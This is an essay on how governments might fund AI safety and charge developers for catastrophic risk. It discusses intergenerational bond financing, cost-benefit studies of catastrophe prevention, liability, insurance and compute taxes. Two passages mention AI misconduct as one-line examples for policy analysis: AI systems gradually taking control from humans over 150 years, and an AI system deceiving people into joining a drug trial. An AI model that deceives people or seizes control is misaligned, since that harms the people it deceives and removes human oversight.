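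Broome and Foley use two islands to explain how later people can repay the present generation without sending money back in time. Smoke from Windward Island drifts onto Leeward Island, and the wind is too strong for the Leeward islanders to send anything back. But if the Windward islanders regularly float gifts downwind, they can clean up their smoke and keep some of the gifts as compensation. Similarly, the present generation leaves later people roads, factories and cities as well as dangers. It can build a little less, spend the savings on prevention, and live as well as before.

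A government can bring this about by selling bonds. People who buy them have less to invest elsewhere, so interest rates rise and the least profitable projects don't go ahead. Later taxpayers repay the bonds, but the money goes to people of their own time who have inherited them, so Broome and Foley say that this is not literally borrowing from the future. Later people do lose the buildings and machines that would otherwise have been built, which in the example would have been worth 15 to them.

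Foley thinks this makes the discount rate irrelevant, because later people both pay and benefit, so nobody has to weigh one generation against another. He is right that impatience no longer matters, but the return on ordinary investment still does. At 6 percent, an investment of 10 grows to 15 in seven years, 50 in about 28 years and 184 in 50 years. If the harm of 50 is half a century away, later people would be better off with the factories than with prevention. At 1.25 percent, the investment takes about 130 years to reach 50, so prevention leaves them better off if the harm would come sooner than that.

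Broome and Foley accept that their plan leaves an injustice in place. If someone harms you every day and you pay them to stop, you are both better off, but they should never have harmed you. Broome and Foley don't think emitters have a right to compensation, but they would pay it because decades of failed climate negotiations convinced them that the present generation won't accept a sacrifice. Their plan would even pay owners to leave their coal and oil in the ground. The equivalent for AI would be to pay developers not to release dangerous models, though, like other subsidies, this could encourage more of what it pays to prevent.

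Debt alone also gives developers no reason to take care. Broome and Foley keep a carbon price to give emitters a reason to cut emissions, use the revenue to lower other taxes, and borrow only what they still need to compensate everyone who would otherwise lose. A government could similarly tax developers for the risk they create and borrow to fund public safety research. It would have less reason to compensate the people who bear the tax, because a tax on excess AI profit falls mainly on shareholders, while a carbon price raises heating bills for poor households.

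For climate change, Broome and Foley propose a World Climate Bank that could sell bonds with terms of up to 300 years, backed by carbon taxes or a share of national revenue. A country's influence over the bank could depend partly on how much damage it faces, so exposed countries would have some say alongside the countries that fund it.

The non-identity problem weakens this plan too. In *Is There a Sacrifice-Free Solution to Climate Change?*, Kelleher (2015) points out that the people who would exist without the policy would not pay for it, because under the policy they are never born. He still supports borrowing to pay for prevention, because he thinks people who never exist lose nothing and those who do exist are no worse off for being born into a world with some debt.

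Broome's later paper, *Efficiency and future generations*, claims less than his work with Foley. It argues that present people need not lose anything and can leave resources at least as useful as before. But this doesn't guarantee that later people will be better off, partly because there may be more of them to share those resources. *The Absurdity of Economists' Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change* (Lawlor, 2016) argues that the idea could harm both present and future generations. For instance, a government might borrow in the name of prevention and spend the money on something else.

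### When the harm is extinction

The example assumes that later people will exist whether or not anyone prevents the harm. If the harm is extinction, nobody will be there to lose the 50, so preventing it leaves nobody 35 better off. Kelleher's argument doesn't solve this problem, because if people who never exist lose nothing, later people lose nothing through extinction and have no reason to pay to avoid it.

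The borrowing could still work, because there will be people to repay the bonds unless prevention fails, in which case nobody will be left to collect. Lenders would charge for that risk. If they wanted to be repaid 15 on average and saw a one-in-ten chance of failure, they would ask for 16.67.

A permanent loss that leaves survivors is worse for the plan. If civilisation collapsed and never recovered, later people would inherit the ruins and also lack whatever the present generation had failed to build. The table shows what later people would lose, using 500 as an illustrative figure for a permanent collapse.

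| Harm | Nobody tries to prevent it | Prevention works | Prevention fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage of 50 | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Permanent collapse | 500 | 15 | 515 |
| Extinction | Nobody exists | 15 | Nobody exists |

Broome's later paper leaves out uncertainty, but nobody knows whether a given AI safety measure will make any difference. If later people pay 15 for a measure that might prevent damage of 50, they gain on average only if the chance that it works is above 30 percent. If the chance is one in 1,000, the harm has to be greater than 15,000. Later people would then be buying insurance, and in 999 cases out of 1,000 they would pay 15 and get nothing. Insurance can be well worth its price, but the claim that nobody makes a sacrifice is no longer true.

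The present generation has a simpler reason to pay. Extinction in the next few decades would kill nearly everyone now alive, so living people would be paying largely to protect themselves.

### What living people would pay to protect themselves

Two studies estimate how much spending this reason can justify. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, considers nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. It uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to put the risk of such a disaster at about 1.85 percent over a decade. It proposes a ten-year package of American spending costing less than $400 billion, which it assumes would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

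To put a price on this, they use the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation uses $7 million as its low figure. The calculation then runs as follows:

- In such a disaster, an American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
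- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes only after ten years, and the government discounts at 7 percent, the highest rate the White House's regulatory office told agencies to use, the value falls to $646 billion.
- Americans already alive would receive about 80 percent of that, or $517 billion.

The benefit to living Americans is therefore greater than the cost, even if we place no value on anyone else. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures. They think a risk reduction of half a percentage point is more likely. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits to Americans are over 20 times the cost.

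The study's figure for the risk reduction is a judgement, and its result depends on that figure. On the cautious figures, the package would leave living Americans worse off if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. The study therefore supports a modest AI levy much better than a huge one. On the same cautious figures, spending $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in 50,000. A 3 percent tax on Anthropic's revenue would raise about $10 billion in ten years if revenue stayed at its early 2026 rate.

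Shulman and Thornley note that a $1 trillion measure that reduced the risk by the same tenth of a percentage point would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers AI alone and gets much larger numbers. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. In his main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it.

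Jones values an American life at $10 million. After he adjusts for ten years of ageing and discounting, that is about 120 times what a person consumes in a year. Halving a 1 percent risk of death is then worth 0.5 percent of 120, or 60 percent of a year's income. On his approximation, the first dollar of spending brings about $3 of benefit. Later dollars bring less, and the best amount to spend is the one at which the last dollar brings exactly $1 of benefit.

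| Assumptions | Best spending each year, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| Main case, also counting one later generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

If the risk were 0.1 percent, the first dollar spent would bring only about 30 cents of benefit, so it would be best to spend nothing. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions and no weight on future generations. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1 percent in almost two thirds.

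The average is a poor basis for a budget because a government doesn't know which of the simulated scenarios matches its own situation. The weakest assumption is how much safety a given amount of spending buys. Nobody has tried to spend even 1 percent of output on AI safety, and the first billions might fund all the good ideas and employ everyone able to carry them out. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying he can't give the exact number.

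One percent of American output is about $290 billion a year, almost nine times Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026. If Jones is even roughly right, ordinary taxpayers would have to cover most of the spending, even with a levy on developers. He ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research, but doesn't answer.

### If future people need not count

If the interests of living people justify the spending, much of the difficulty about future people disappears. Voters can approve a safety levy for their own sake, and the people who decide, pay and benefit are largely the same, at least within one country. The case for making later taxpayers pay is also weaker. Shulman and Thornley estimate that living Americans receive 80 percent of the benefit. If they paid in proportion, they would cover $320 billion of the $400 billion cost and could leave $80 billion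 as debt.

This reasoning leaves out anything that helps only later people. Shulman and Thornley's example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, which would save hardly anyone now alive. They would have the government fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year.

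People may choose to give more to future generations once they think about the long term. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 percent of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

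Some philosophers hold that losing all future generations would be so bad that slightly reducing the chance of it is worth almost any present cost. Shulman and Thornley reply that voters would throw out a government that acted on this view, and that little would be lost by not acting on it, because the benefits of the best measures already exceed their costs. Extra measures also reduce risk by less when others are already in place. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered germ starts to spread and a 10 percent chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and lower the total by half a percentage point. If early detection had already halved the second chance, safer laboratories would lower the total by only a quarter of a point.

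This argument is persuasive while governments spend so little, and for disasters that would also kill people alive today. It doesn't cover a danger that begins after everyone now alive has died. If developers built systems that slowly took control from humans over 150 years, a government that counted only the living would have almost no reason to stop them.

### Commissioners and constitutions

A 2015 Welsh law created a Future Generations Commissioner and required public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner can review their decisions and make recommendations, and public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow those recommendations unless they have a good reason not to. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway near Newport that was expected to cost over £1 billion, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister cited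 both cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to say how much Howe's opposition mattered.

A similar commissioner for AI could publish estimates of the risk to later people and make a legislature explain why it had ignored the estimates. But the commissioner would be guessing what later people want, since they can't correct or dismiss anyone who speaks for them. People alive now can, and they have ended or weakened such posts before. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 who could ask for time to comment on bills, but it let the post lapse after one term. Hungary made its separate commissioner a deputy to a general ombudsman in 2012.

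Constitutional duties are harder to remove. Since 1994, Germany's constitution has required the state to protect the natural foundations of life with future generations in mind. In 2021 the constitutional court ruled that a climate law left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030, and parliament then set stricter targets. However, the court relied on the future freedom of the young people who brought the case, instead of the rights of the unborn. A court would also find it harder to judge an AI law, because scientists can estimate how much carbon dioxide can be emitted within a temperature limit, but nobody has a comparable estimate for AI risk.

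### Norway's fund and Alaska's dividend

A government can also save money for future generations instead of appointing someone to speak for them. The US Nuclear Waste Fund collected money from electricity users to pay for waste that will outlast them. Norway and Alaska have saved oil revenue, but they divide it very differently between present and future citizens.

Norway puts all of the state's net income from oil and gas into a fund that invests abroad. Under a guideline from 2001, the government's average spending from the fund, over good and bad years, should not exceed the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4 percent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. The money it spends goes through the national budget, so Norwegians receive it as public services or lower taxes.

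Alaska's constitution requires the state to save at least 25 percent of its mineral royalties in a fund and bars it from spending the principal. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. Under a 2018 law, legislators can take about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year and decide how to split it between dividends and public services.

Suppose each place receives $100 of oil income, Alaska saves only the minimum, and both funds earn 4 percent a year after inflation.

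| | Norway's rule | Alaska's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Saved at the start | $100 | $25 |
| Available to spend at once | $0 | $75 |
| Paid out in the first year | $3.00 | $1.25 |
| Paid out after 50 years | $4.93 | $0.76 |

Most of the difference comes from how much each government saves, not from the dividend. Alaska has often saved more than the minimum, and later Alaskans may still use roads and schools that the $75 paid for. Even so, Norway's rule is much more generous to people who aren't born yet.

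It also depends on restraint, because the Norwegian parliament can ignore the guideline at any time. Alaska's dividend gives every resident a reason to defend the fund against politicians who want to spend it, but also a reason to demand larger cheques. Sanders's fund would pay out at about the same rate as Alaska's.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, give a reason for a figure in this range. They imagine an economy in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and reinvest a rising share of it in their own growth. People must then decide how much to take each year and how much to leave invested. In a simple version of the problem, the best tax rate on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4 percent. A society that cares more about future generations would therefore take less now.

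Korinek and Lockwood leave out the risk of extinction, which no savings fund can insure against. A fund helps later people only if they exist and someone will buy its shares from them. Saving suits the revenue from a windfall tax, but when governments raise money to reduce catastrophic risk, they help later people more by spending it on prevention now.

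## The case against a special tax on frontier AI

Governments could pay for prevention out of almost any tax, so the dangers of AI don't by themselves justify a special one. Some opponents think AI does outsiders more good than harm. Others agree that developers should pay for the risks they create, but would charge them in a different way.

### Benefits that developers don't keep

Under Pigou's rule, governments should subsidise an activity rather than tax it if one more unit does outsiders more good than harm. The economist Brian Albrecht uses this reasoning in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026) to ask whether governments should subsidise computing power.

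He describes two ways outsiders might gain. First, a company that makes chips or trains models learns how to do it more cheaply, and other companies learn from it without paying. Second, computing is a general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity. Better chips help drug researchers and weather forecasters in ways the chipmaker can't charge for, and these customers' orders fund improvements that make chips cheaper for later buyers.

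Albrecht concludes only that Pigou's rule doesn't obviously favour a tax. He does not recommend a subsidy, because he suspects much of the learning stays inside Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and he distrusts arguments from externalities, since people can assert whichever ones suit them.

NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports a 2004 estimate by climate economist William Nordhaus that innovators in American business have kept about 2.2 percent of the value they created since the Second World War. They capture about 7 percent at first, and competition then reduces those profits by roughly 20 percent a year. Customers receive most of the rest through lower prices.

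If AI follows this pattern, people abroad have much more to gain from the technology than from a tax on it. Suppose AI creates $100 of value, developers keep $2.20, and people abroad get half of the rest, or $48.90. A tax that took half of the developers' share and sent it all abroad would give them $1.10. If the tax also reduced AI's benefits by 2.3 percent, they would lose more than they gained from it.

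However, frontier AI companies may keep more than the 2.2 percent of value that past innovators kept. Sanders's office expects a half share in the companies covered by his bill to be worth $7 trillion, which values them at about $14 trillion. If that were 2.2 percent of AI's value, the total would be about $636 trillion, more than five years of world output. Investors more likely expect AI companies to keep a much larger share than past innovators did. They may be wrong. Nordhaus calculated that the rise in internet stocks from 1995 to 2000 was roughly consistent with the new companies keeping 90 percent of the gains, but those stocks then collapsed.

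Developers might still have to pay for the harm even if the benefits are very large. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Weil (2024) argues that governments should reward benefits and charge for risks separately. Suppose each batch of computing does outsiders 5 of good and 3 of harm, and a safeguard that costs 1 would cut the harm to 1. If the government paid a fixed subsidy of 2, the difference between the good and the harm, the developer would have no reason to buy the safeguard. If it instead paid 5 for the good and charged for the harm, the developer would net 2 without the safeguard and 3 after buying it.

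Separate treatment also matters because the people who benefit are often not the people who are harmed. The time a bakery in Lyon saves on its email doesn't compensate a patient in Japan whose records were stolen.

Nordhaus's figure can't show whether an extra unit of computing should be taxed or subsidized, because it is an average across half a century of inventions and leaves out harm. Economists would have to measure the benefits and harms of the same change. For example, when a developer releases a cheaper model, economists could estimate how much other businesses gain beyond what they pay for it and how much losses from cyberattacks rise.

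### Taxes that miss the danger

A carbon tax works well partly because every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage. Governments have no equivalent measure for AI, since tokens and computing power show how much people use it, not how much it harms others.

Faivre and Cen point out that a token tax does not cover the training of new models, which is where dangerous abilities come from. A tax that starts at a certain model size gives developers a reason to stay just below it. A tax on all training would discourage ordinary companies from adapting a model to their own needs, even when the adapted model works better. In his Economic Forces article, Albrecht adds that lawmakers would have to decide whether to tax the computing a chip does to draw a video game or a phone does to correct spelling.

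The order in which developers reach an ability may matter more than any of this. The first model that can help design a biological weapon may add far more risk than the second or third, whereas a thousand cars do about a thousand times the damage of one. The three training runs in the table use the same amount of computing, so a tax on computing charges them equally, at a rate of 34, which is their average harm.

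| Training run | Developer's gain | Harm it adds | Gain minus harm | Result of a tax of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to reach the ability | 60 | 90 | −30 | Goes ahead |
| Second | 20 | 6 | +14 | Does not go ahead |
| Third | 15 | 6 | +9 | Does not go ahead |

Without a tax, all three runs go ahead and the world loses 7 overall. The uniform tax stops the two that do more good than harm but not the dangerous one, so the loss grows to 30. A tax based on risk would charge 90 to whichever developer came first. None of the three would pay that much, so the loss would be zero. A uniform rate above 60 would also stop all three, but it would charge the same amount for an equally large weather forecasting run.

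Later developers aren't always this harmless. One that lets anybody download its model might add more risk than the first developer did. Weil gives the example of a release that helps competitors catch up and so pushes the leader to hurry and take less care. A tax office would find it very hard to estimate this added risk.

Supporters could respond by pricing the risk more directly. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, starts with the US government's practice of charging nuclear power companies for protection against very large claims. The fee was a fixed rate multiplied by a plant's maximum output, so careful and careless operators paid the same for plants of the same size. Trout proposes a compulsory fee on each large AI training run, based on regular surveys of experts on how likely particular disasters are.

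The survey would pay people more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if respondents expect 10 percent to call a model very dangerous and 30 percent do, those 30 percent earn a bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to do so. Developers have a reason to lie because they pay the fee. The government could therefore ignore each developer's answers when it calculates that developer's own fee.

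This is cleverer than counting tokens, but it rewards surprising agreement rather than accuracy, and nobody can check a forecast of a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe in time to correct the fee. Trout would also tie the fee to computing power, adjusted for more efficient methods, so the fee would be the same for the first and second runs in the table unless the survey covered them separately.

The mismatch matters less for taxes that fund oversight or share AI's gains, because those taxes don't have to match the danger. For example, heavy use of computing is a fair guide to which companies need inspecting.

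Data on real attacks could show how serious the problem is for corrective taxes. If a model's scores on hacking tests predicted how often investigators found criminals using it, a government could base the tax rate on those scores. Setting the rate would be mostly guesswork if the scores predicted this no better than token counts do.

### Taxing what people spend

When the aim is to raise money, Korinek and Lockwood would start with general consumption taxes. They consider a period in which AI has taken over much of people's work, so wage taxes bring in less, but people still do most of the consuming.

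A consumption tax reaches wealth that a wage tax misses. Suppose someone has $100 in wages and $100 in savings, and spends it all. With a 25 percent tax on purchases, the $200 buys $160 of goods and the government collects $40. A 20 percent tax on both the wages and the savings would have the same effect. An AI shareholder who earns no wages therefore also pays the tax when they spend their wealth. The tax doesn't penalise saving, as long as the rate stays the same from year to year.

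Korinek and Lockwood accept token taxes on households as a form of consumption tax, but not on businesses. They cite a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which showed that governments should generally tax finished goods rather than the inputs used to make them. A tax on computing raises costs for a drug company, then for the hospital that buys the drug. Korinek and Lockwood would mainly reserve such taxes for a later economy they imagine, in which AI systems produce most of the value.

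Leddy reports in *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* that the Bipartisan Policy Center thinks other general reforms, such as a higher corporate tax rate or smaller tax breaks for investment income, would be simpler and more durable than an AI tax and could raise more money. These reforms would also reduce the tax advantage that software has over workers, which Casar's bill targets.

General consumption taxes come close to meeting the matching principle, because a country's residents vote on the tax, pay most of it and receive the services it funds. For the same reason, these taxes do little for people abroad. If software from California replaces clerks in Manila, the clerks spend less and the Philippines collects less tax, while the software company's shareholders spend mostly in richer countries.

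Korinek and Lockwood's ranking is also narrower in scope than opponents of a special tax sometimes suggest. In a footnote they set aside taxes that correct the harms of AI, including existential risk, and elsewhere they list taxes on harmful externalities among the sound policies for today's economy. They also favor heavy taxes on profits above an ordinary return, since such taxes needn't discourage investment. A government could follow their advice on revenue and still tax developers for the dangers they create.

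Whether to add a special profit tax depends on how much of developers' profit exceeds the return investors needed to fund them. That is hard to measure, because a company that succeeds despite a high risk of failure looks unusually profitable even if its investors earned only a fair return for that risk. Economists would have to count the investors who lost everything on failed AI companies as well as those who did well.

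### Safety rules

A tax lets each company decide how far to cut back. This is useful when thousands of factories face different costs that no official could know. But with only a handful of frontier developers, a government could instead examine each new model and forbid the release of any that is too dangerous.

A company might also treat a tax as permission to cause the harm being taxed. In an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and late pick-ups roughly doubled. Parents seem to have felt they were now paying for the extra time. Executives may not react as the parents did, but Faivre and Cen worry about the same effect in cases where money can't undo the harm.

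Weil doubts that rules alone would be enough. Nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so officials can require only the precautions that developers have already invented. A company that has to pay for harm has a reason to look for better ones. Rules and charges can also be combined, since a levy could pay for inspectors. Serious incidents caused by models that complied with every rule would support Weil's case for an additional charge. If such incidents were rare, rules would probably be enough.

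### Making developers pay damages

Weil would make lawsuits the main way of charging developers for harm. He thinks a tax suits climate change because scientists can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide but can't trace a particular flood to a particular power station. He expects the opposite with AI, where officials can't easily estimate how much risk a model adds but investigators may be able to trace a particular harm to the system that caused it.

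American law usually requires victims to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to a tiger whose owner has to pay if it bites a neighbour, however good the cage was. Under this rule, called strict liability, a developer would pay even if it had followed every standard precaution.

Lawsuits partly settle who decides and who benefits, because a court decides whether the developer must pay the victim. The Japanese patient would not need a vote in the United States or a share of American tax revenue, but would have to show which model the thief used and find a court that could make the developer pay. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments.

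Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent damage greater than it can pay for. Suppose a developer has $20 billion, and its model has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than its $20 billion, so its expected loss is $20 million. A safeguard that costs $100 million and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million. It would save the company only $10 million, so the company wouldn't buy it. If the catastrophe also destroyed the courts, the company would pay nothing.

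Weil's answer is to charge for the risk of a catastrophe when an AI system causes a smaller harm. He imagines a system that runs a drug trial and tricks 100 people into taking part. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. Suppose the court also finds that using such a deceptive system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation for their own losses.

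Using punitive damages to cover uninsurable harm requires near misses to be much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that if 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts that amount at no more than about $20 billion for one company, so the system could handle a catastrophe of up to about $20 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be about $200 billion.

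Trout raised other objections in his 2024 paper. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and American constitutional law may forbid it. Juries' estimates of unrealised risk would vary widely, and a developer might gain more by spending on good lawyers than on better safeguards. Weil accepts that estimating this risk would be difficult, but points out that every safety policy depends on such estimates, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed. Legislators could also write the rule instead of waiting for judges to develop it.

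Good records of AI incidents would help to show whether lawsuits could replace a tax. If investigators could trace many near misses to particular models each year, lawsuits might achieve much of what a tax would. If near misses were rare, or nobody could tell which model was involved, developers could ignore the threat of being sued.

### Insurance and payment in advance

Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could release a model only if it found an insurer or set aside enough money of its own. An insured developer would start paying for risk at once through its premiums, and its insurer would have its own reason to check the safeguards.

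Little such insurance exists. In his 2025 paper, Trout found that ordinary business policies probably cover most of the small AI accidents so far but almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. He thought a $20 billion claim would bankrupt smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, but not Google or Microsoft. His figures are already old, since he put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year and the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

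Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophes, ideally from a specialised insurer that the developers own together, so that each would lose money if another were careless. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. He doesn't expect insurance to replace regulation (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). Trout's employer underwrites AI risks and might gain from a mandate, though it didn't fund the research.

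Insurance alone would still cover only a small part of the largest risks. If the developer with $20 billion bought another $20 billion of cover, it and its insurer could together pay $40 billion of the $1 trillion. Their expected loss would be $40 million, or 4 percent of the expected harm.

A government could cover the rest, as the United States does for nuclear accidents. Under the 1957 Price-Anderson Act, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends as a model, insurers pay about the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry as a whole pays about the next $13 billion, and the government pays the remainder. If an accident caused $100 billion of damage, taxpayers would pay about $86.5 billion. The government can ask for safety measures and premiums in return, and so far the nuclear scheme has earned the government a small profit.

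Weil rejects this model for AI because a developer whose losses are capped has less reason to prevent the worst disasters. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the related concern that the public would unfairly bear the losses while companies kept the profits. Taxpayers in the developer's home country might also refuse to compensate victims abroad.

Trout's fee on training runs avoids the limit because the developer pays before any harm happens. In the example, the fee would be $1 billion, the full expected harm. The $100 million safeguard would reduce the fee by $500 million, so the developer would buy it. The fee works even for extinction, when nobody would be left to sue. Trout notes that it amounts to a Pigouvian tax. The fee is therefore not a real alternative to a corrective tax for risks that no company or insurer could cover.

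### Investment and competition

The remaining arguments are about how a tax would affect the AI industry. Some rest on economic models, while others are predictions not backed by calculations.

Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, a Tax Foundation article from August 2026, examine a bill by Senator Mark Warner. American companies can now deduct the whole cost of new equipment from their taxable income in the first year. Warner would make the owners of many AI data centres spread the deduction over several years. The Tax Foundation's model produced these estimates for 2027 to 2036:

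| Effect of Warner's bill | Central estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue if the economy's size doesn't change | $29.9 billion |
| Revenue after the economy shrinks slightly | $18.2 billion |
| Long-run loss of output | Less than 0.05 percent |

The bill would shrink the economy slightly, which would cost the government almost two fifths of the revenue the bill would otherwise raise. It would also raise little in the long run, because companies would still take the same deductions, only later, and by 2034 it would be losing money.

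The same article warns that the bill could drive AI investment overseas, but gives no estimate of how much would leave. Supporters of AI taxes can point out that the modelled damage is small. However, Warner's bill is mild, and the model does not cover a tax that takes half of a company's shares.

In *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, the free-market research group R Street predicts that Sanders's bill would hand China the lead in AI, but it offers no estimate of its own. Its main economic argument is that OpenAI and Anthropic have no profits to share and need their revenue to develop new models. R Street partly misreads the bill, which would collect the tax in shares. The companies would keep their cash, although raising more from investors would become more expensive.

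R Street's argument about bailouts doesn't depend on that mistake. Lenders may expect a government that owns half of a company to rescue it, so they monitor its risks less closely. The United States repeatedly rescued its government-sponsored enterprises, such as the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, although their bonds stated that the government didn't guarantee them. A president might also press AI companies for larger dividends before an election. These are good reasons to prefer a tax paid in cash, but not to reject every AI tax.

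Which country leads in AI matters less to people outside the United States and China. A clinic in Nairobi needs models that are cheap and hard to misuse, wherever they come from. An American tax would hurt the clinic if it shifted development to less careful companies. The tax would help the clinic if it made careful companies safer without driving their customers elsewhere.

Virginia's new tax on data centres' electricity could provide some of the missing evidence. If construction there falls behind construction in similar states without such a tax, researchers could use the gap to estimate how strongly investment responds. Moving a data centre to Ohio is much easier than moving a developer to another country, so the estimate would probably overstate the effect of a national tax on developers.

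## Whether governments charge for harm done to foreigners

Suppose one more unit of computing does $100 of harm worldwide. Pigou's rule, applied to the whole world, puts the tax at $100 wherever the victims live. A government that cares only about its own residents would use a different rule:

t = s × D

Here t is the tax on one more unit, D is the harm that unit does to everyone, and s is the country's own share of that harm. If D is $100, a country that bears 4 percent of the harm charges $4, and one that bears 26 percent charges $26.

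The United States has roughly 4 percent of the world's people and 26 percent of its output. The population share suits a harm that strikes people at the same rate everywhere, such as an engineered virus. The output share suits financial losses, because Americans have more money to lose. If the unit earns the developer $30, the developer will pay either tax and carry on, at a net loss to the world of $70. Voters in the earlier example likewise rejected the safety-testing levy because 90 percent of the harm it would have prevented was abroad.

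Countries that set the tax together charge for their combined share of the harm. If three countries bear 26, 17 and 15 percent of a $100 harm, they charge $58 and the developer stops. If the developer instead moves to a small country that bears 0.1 percent, its tax falls to 10 cents.

A government that ignores harm to foreigners might still charge a great deal for catastrophic risk. If the expected harm is $100 billion, as in the earlier example of a one-in-a-thousand risk, a country that bears 26 percent of it would charge $26 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

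Governments may treat foreigners better or worse than the formula predicts. American climate policy provides a test, because officials have calculated climate damage both with and without the harm to foreigners.

### The American price of a ton of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. It is not a tax. American agencies began using it in 2008 to judge whether regulations were worth their cost. A rule that costs industry $30 for each ton it prevents is worth its cost if the social cost is $50, but not if it is $7.

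GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by the audit office of Congress, compares US government estimates of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. The estimate was $50 when officials counted harm worldwide and $7 when they counted only harm inside the United States. Both estimates use the same models and the same 3 percent discount rate, so leaving out foreigners explains the whole sevenfold difference. The United States bears 14 percent of the harm in these estimates, which is between its shares of world population and output.

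The figure that agencies used depended on the president. The table combines GAO's figures with the history in the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025).

| Period | Whose harm counted | Discount rate | Official cost of a ton emitted in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, under Obama | Everyone's | 2.5% | $50 |
| 2017–2021, under Trump | Americans' | 3% | $8 |
| 2021, under Biden | Everyone's | 2.5% | $89 |
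| 2023, under Biden | Everyone's | 2.5% to 1.5% | $140 to $380 |
| Since 2025, under Trump | Nobody's, in most decisions | None | No official figure |

The estimates use dollars of different years, and newer research and lower discount rates explain much of the rise in 2023. The estimate fell in 2017 mostly because it no longer counted harm outside the United States. The first Trump administration also used a 7 percent discount rate, which put the figure as low as $1.

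Supporters of the global figure argue that harm abroad also hurts Americans, for example when a drought overseas disrupts companies they own. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Didn't Use Best Available Science to Estimate the Costs*, the National Academies of Sciences criticized the $7 figure on the related ground that nobody had built the models to separate out one country's damage.

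Another argument for charging for harm to foreigners is reciprocity. Suppose two countries each have a factory that earns $70 per unit of output, and each unit does $100 of damage, split equally between the two countries. If each country charges its factory only for the damage done at home, the charge is $50 and both factories keep running. For each unit the two factories make, each country gains $70 and loses $100, leaving it $30 worse off than if both factories had stopped. Both countries would therefore gain by agreeing to charge the full $100, which would stop the factories. Critics doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate.

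Reciprocity could lead governments to charge for the harm frontier AI does to foreigners, but mainly between the United States and China. Kenya has no frontier developer to restrain in exchange for American restraint, so reciprocity gives Americans no selfish reason to count harm to Kenyans.

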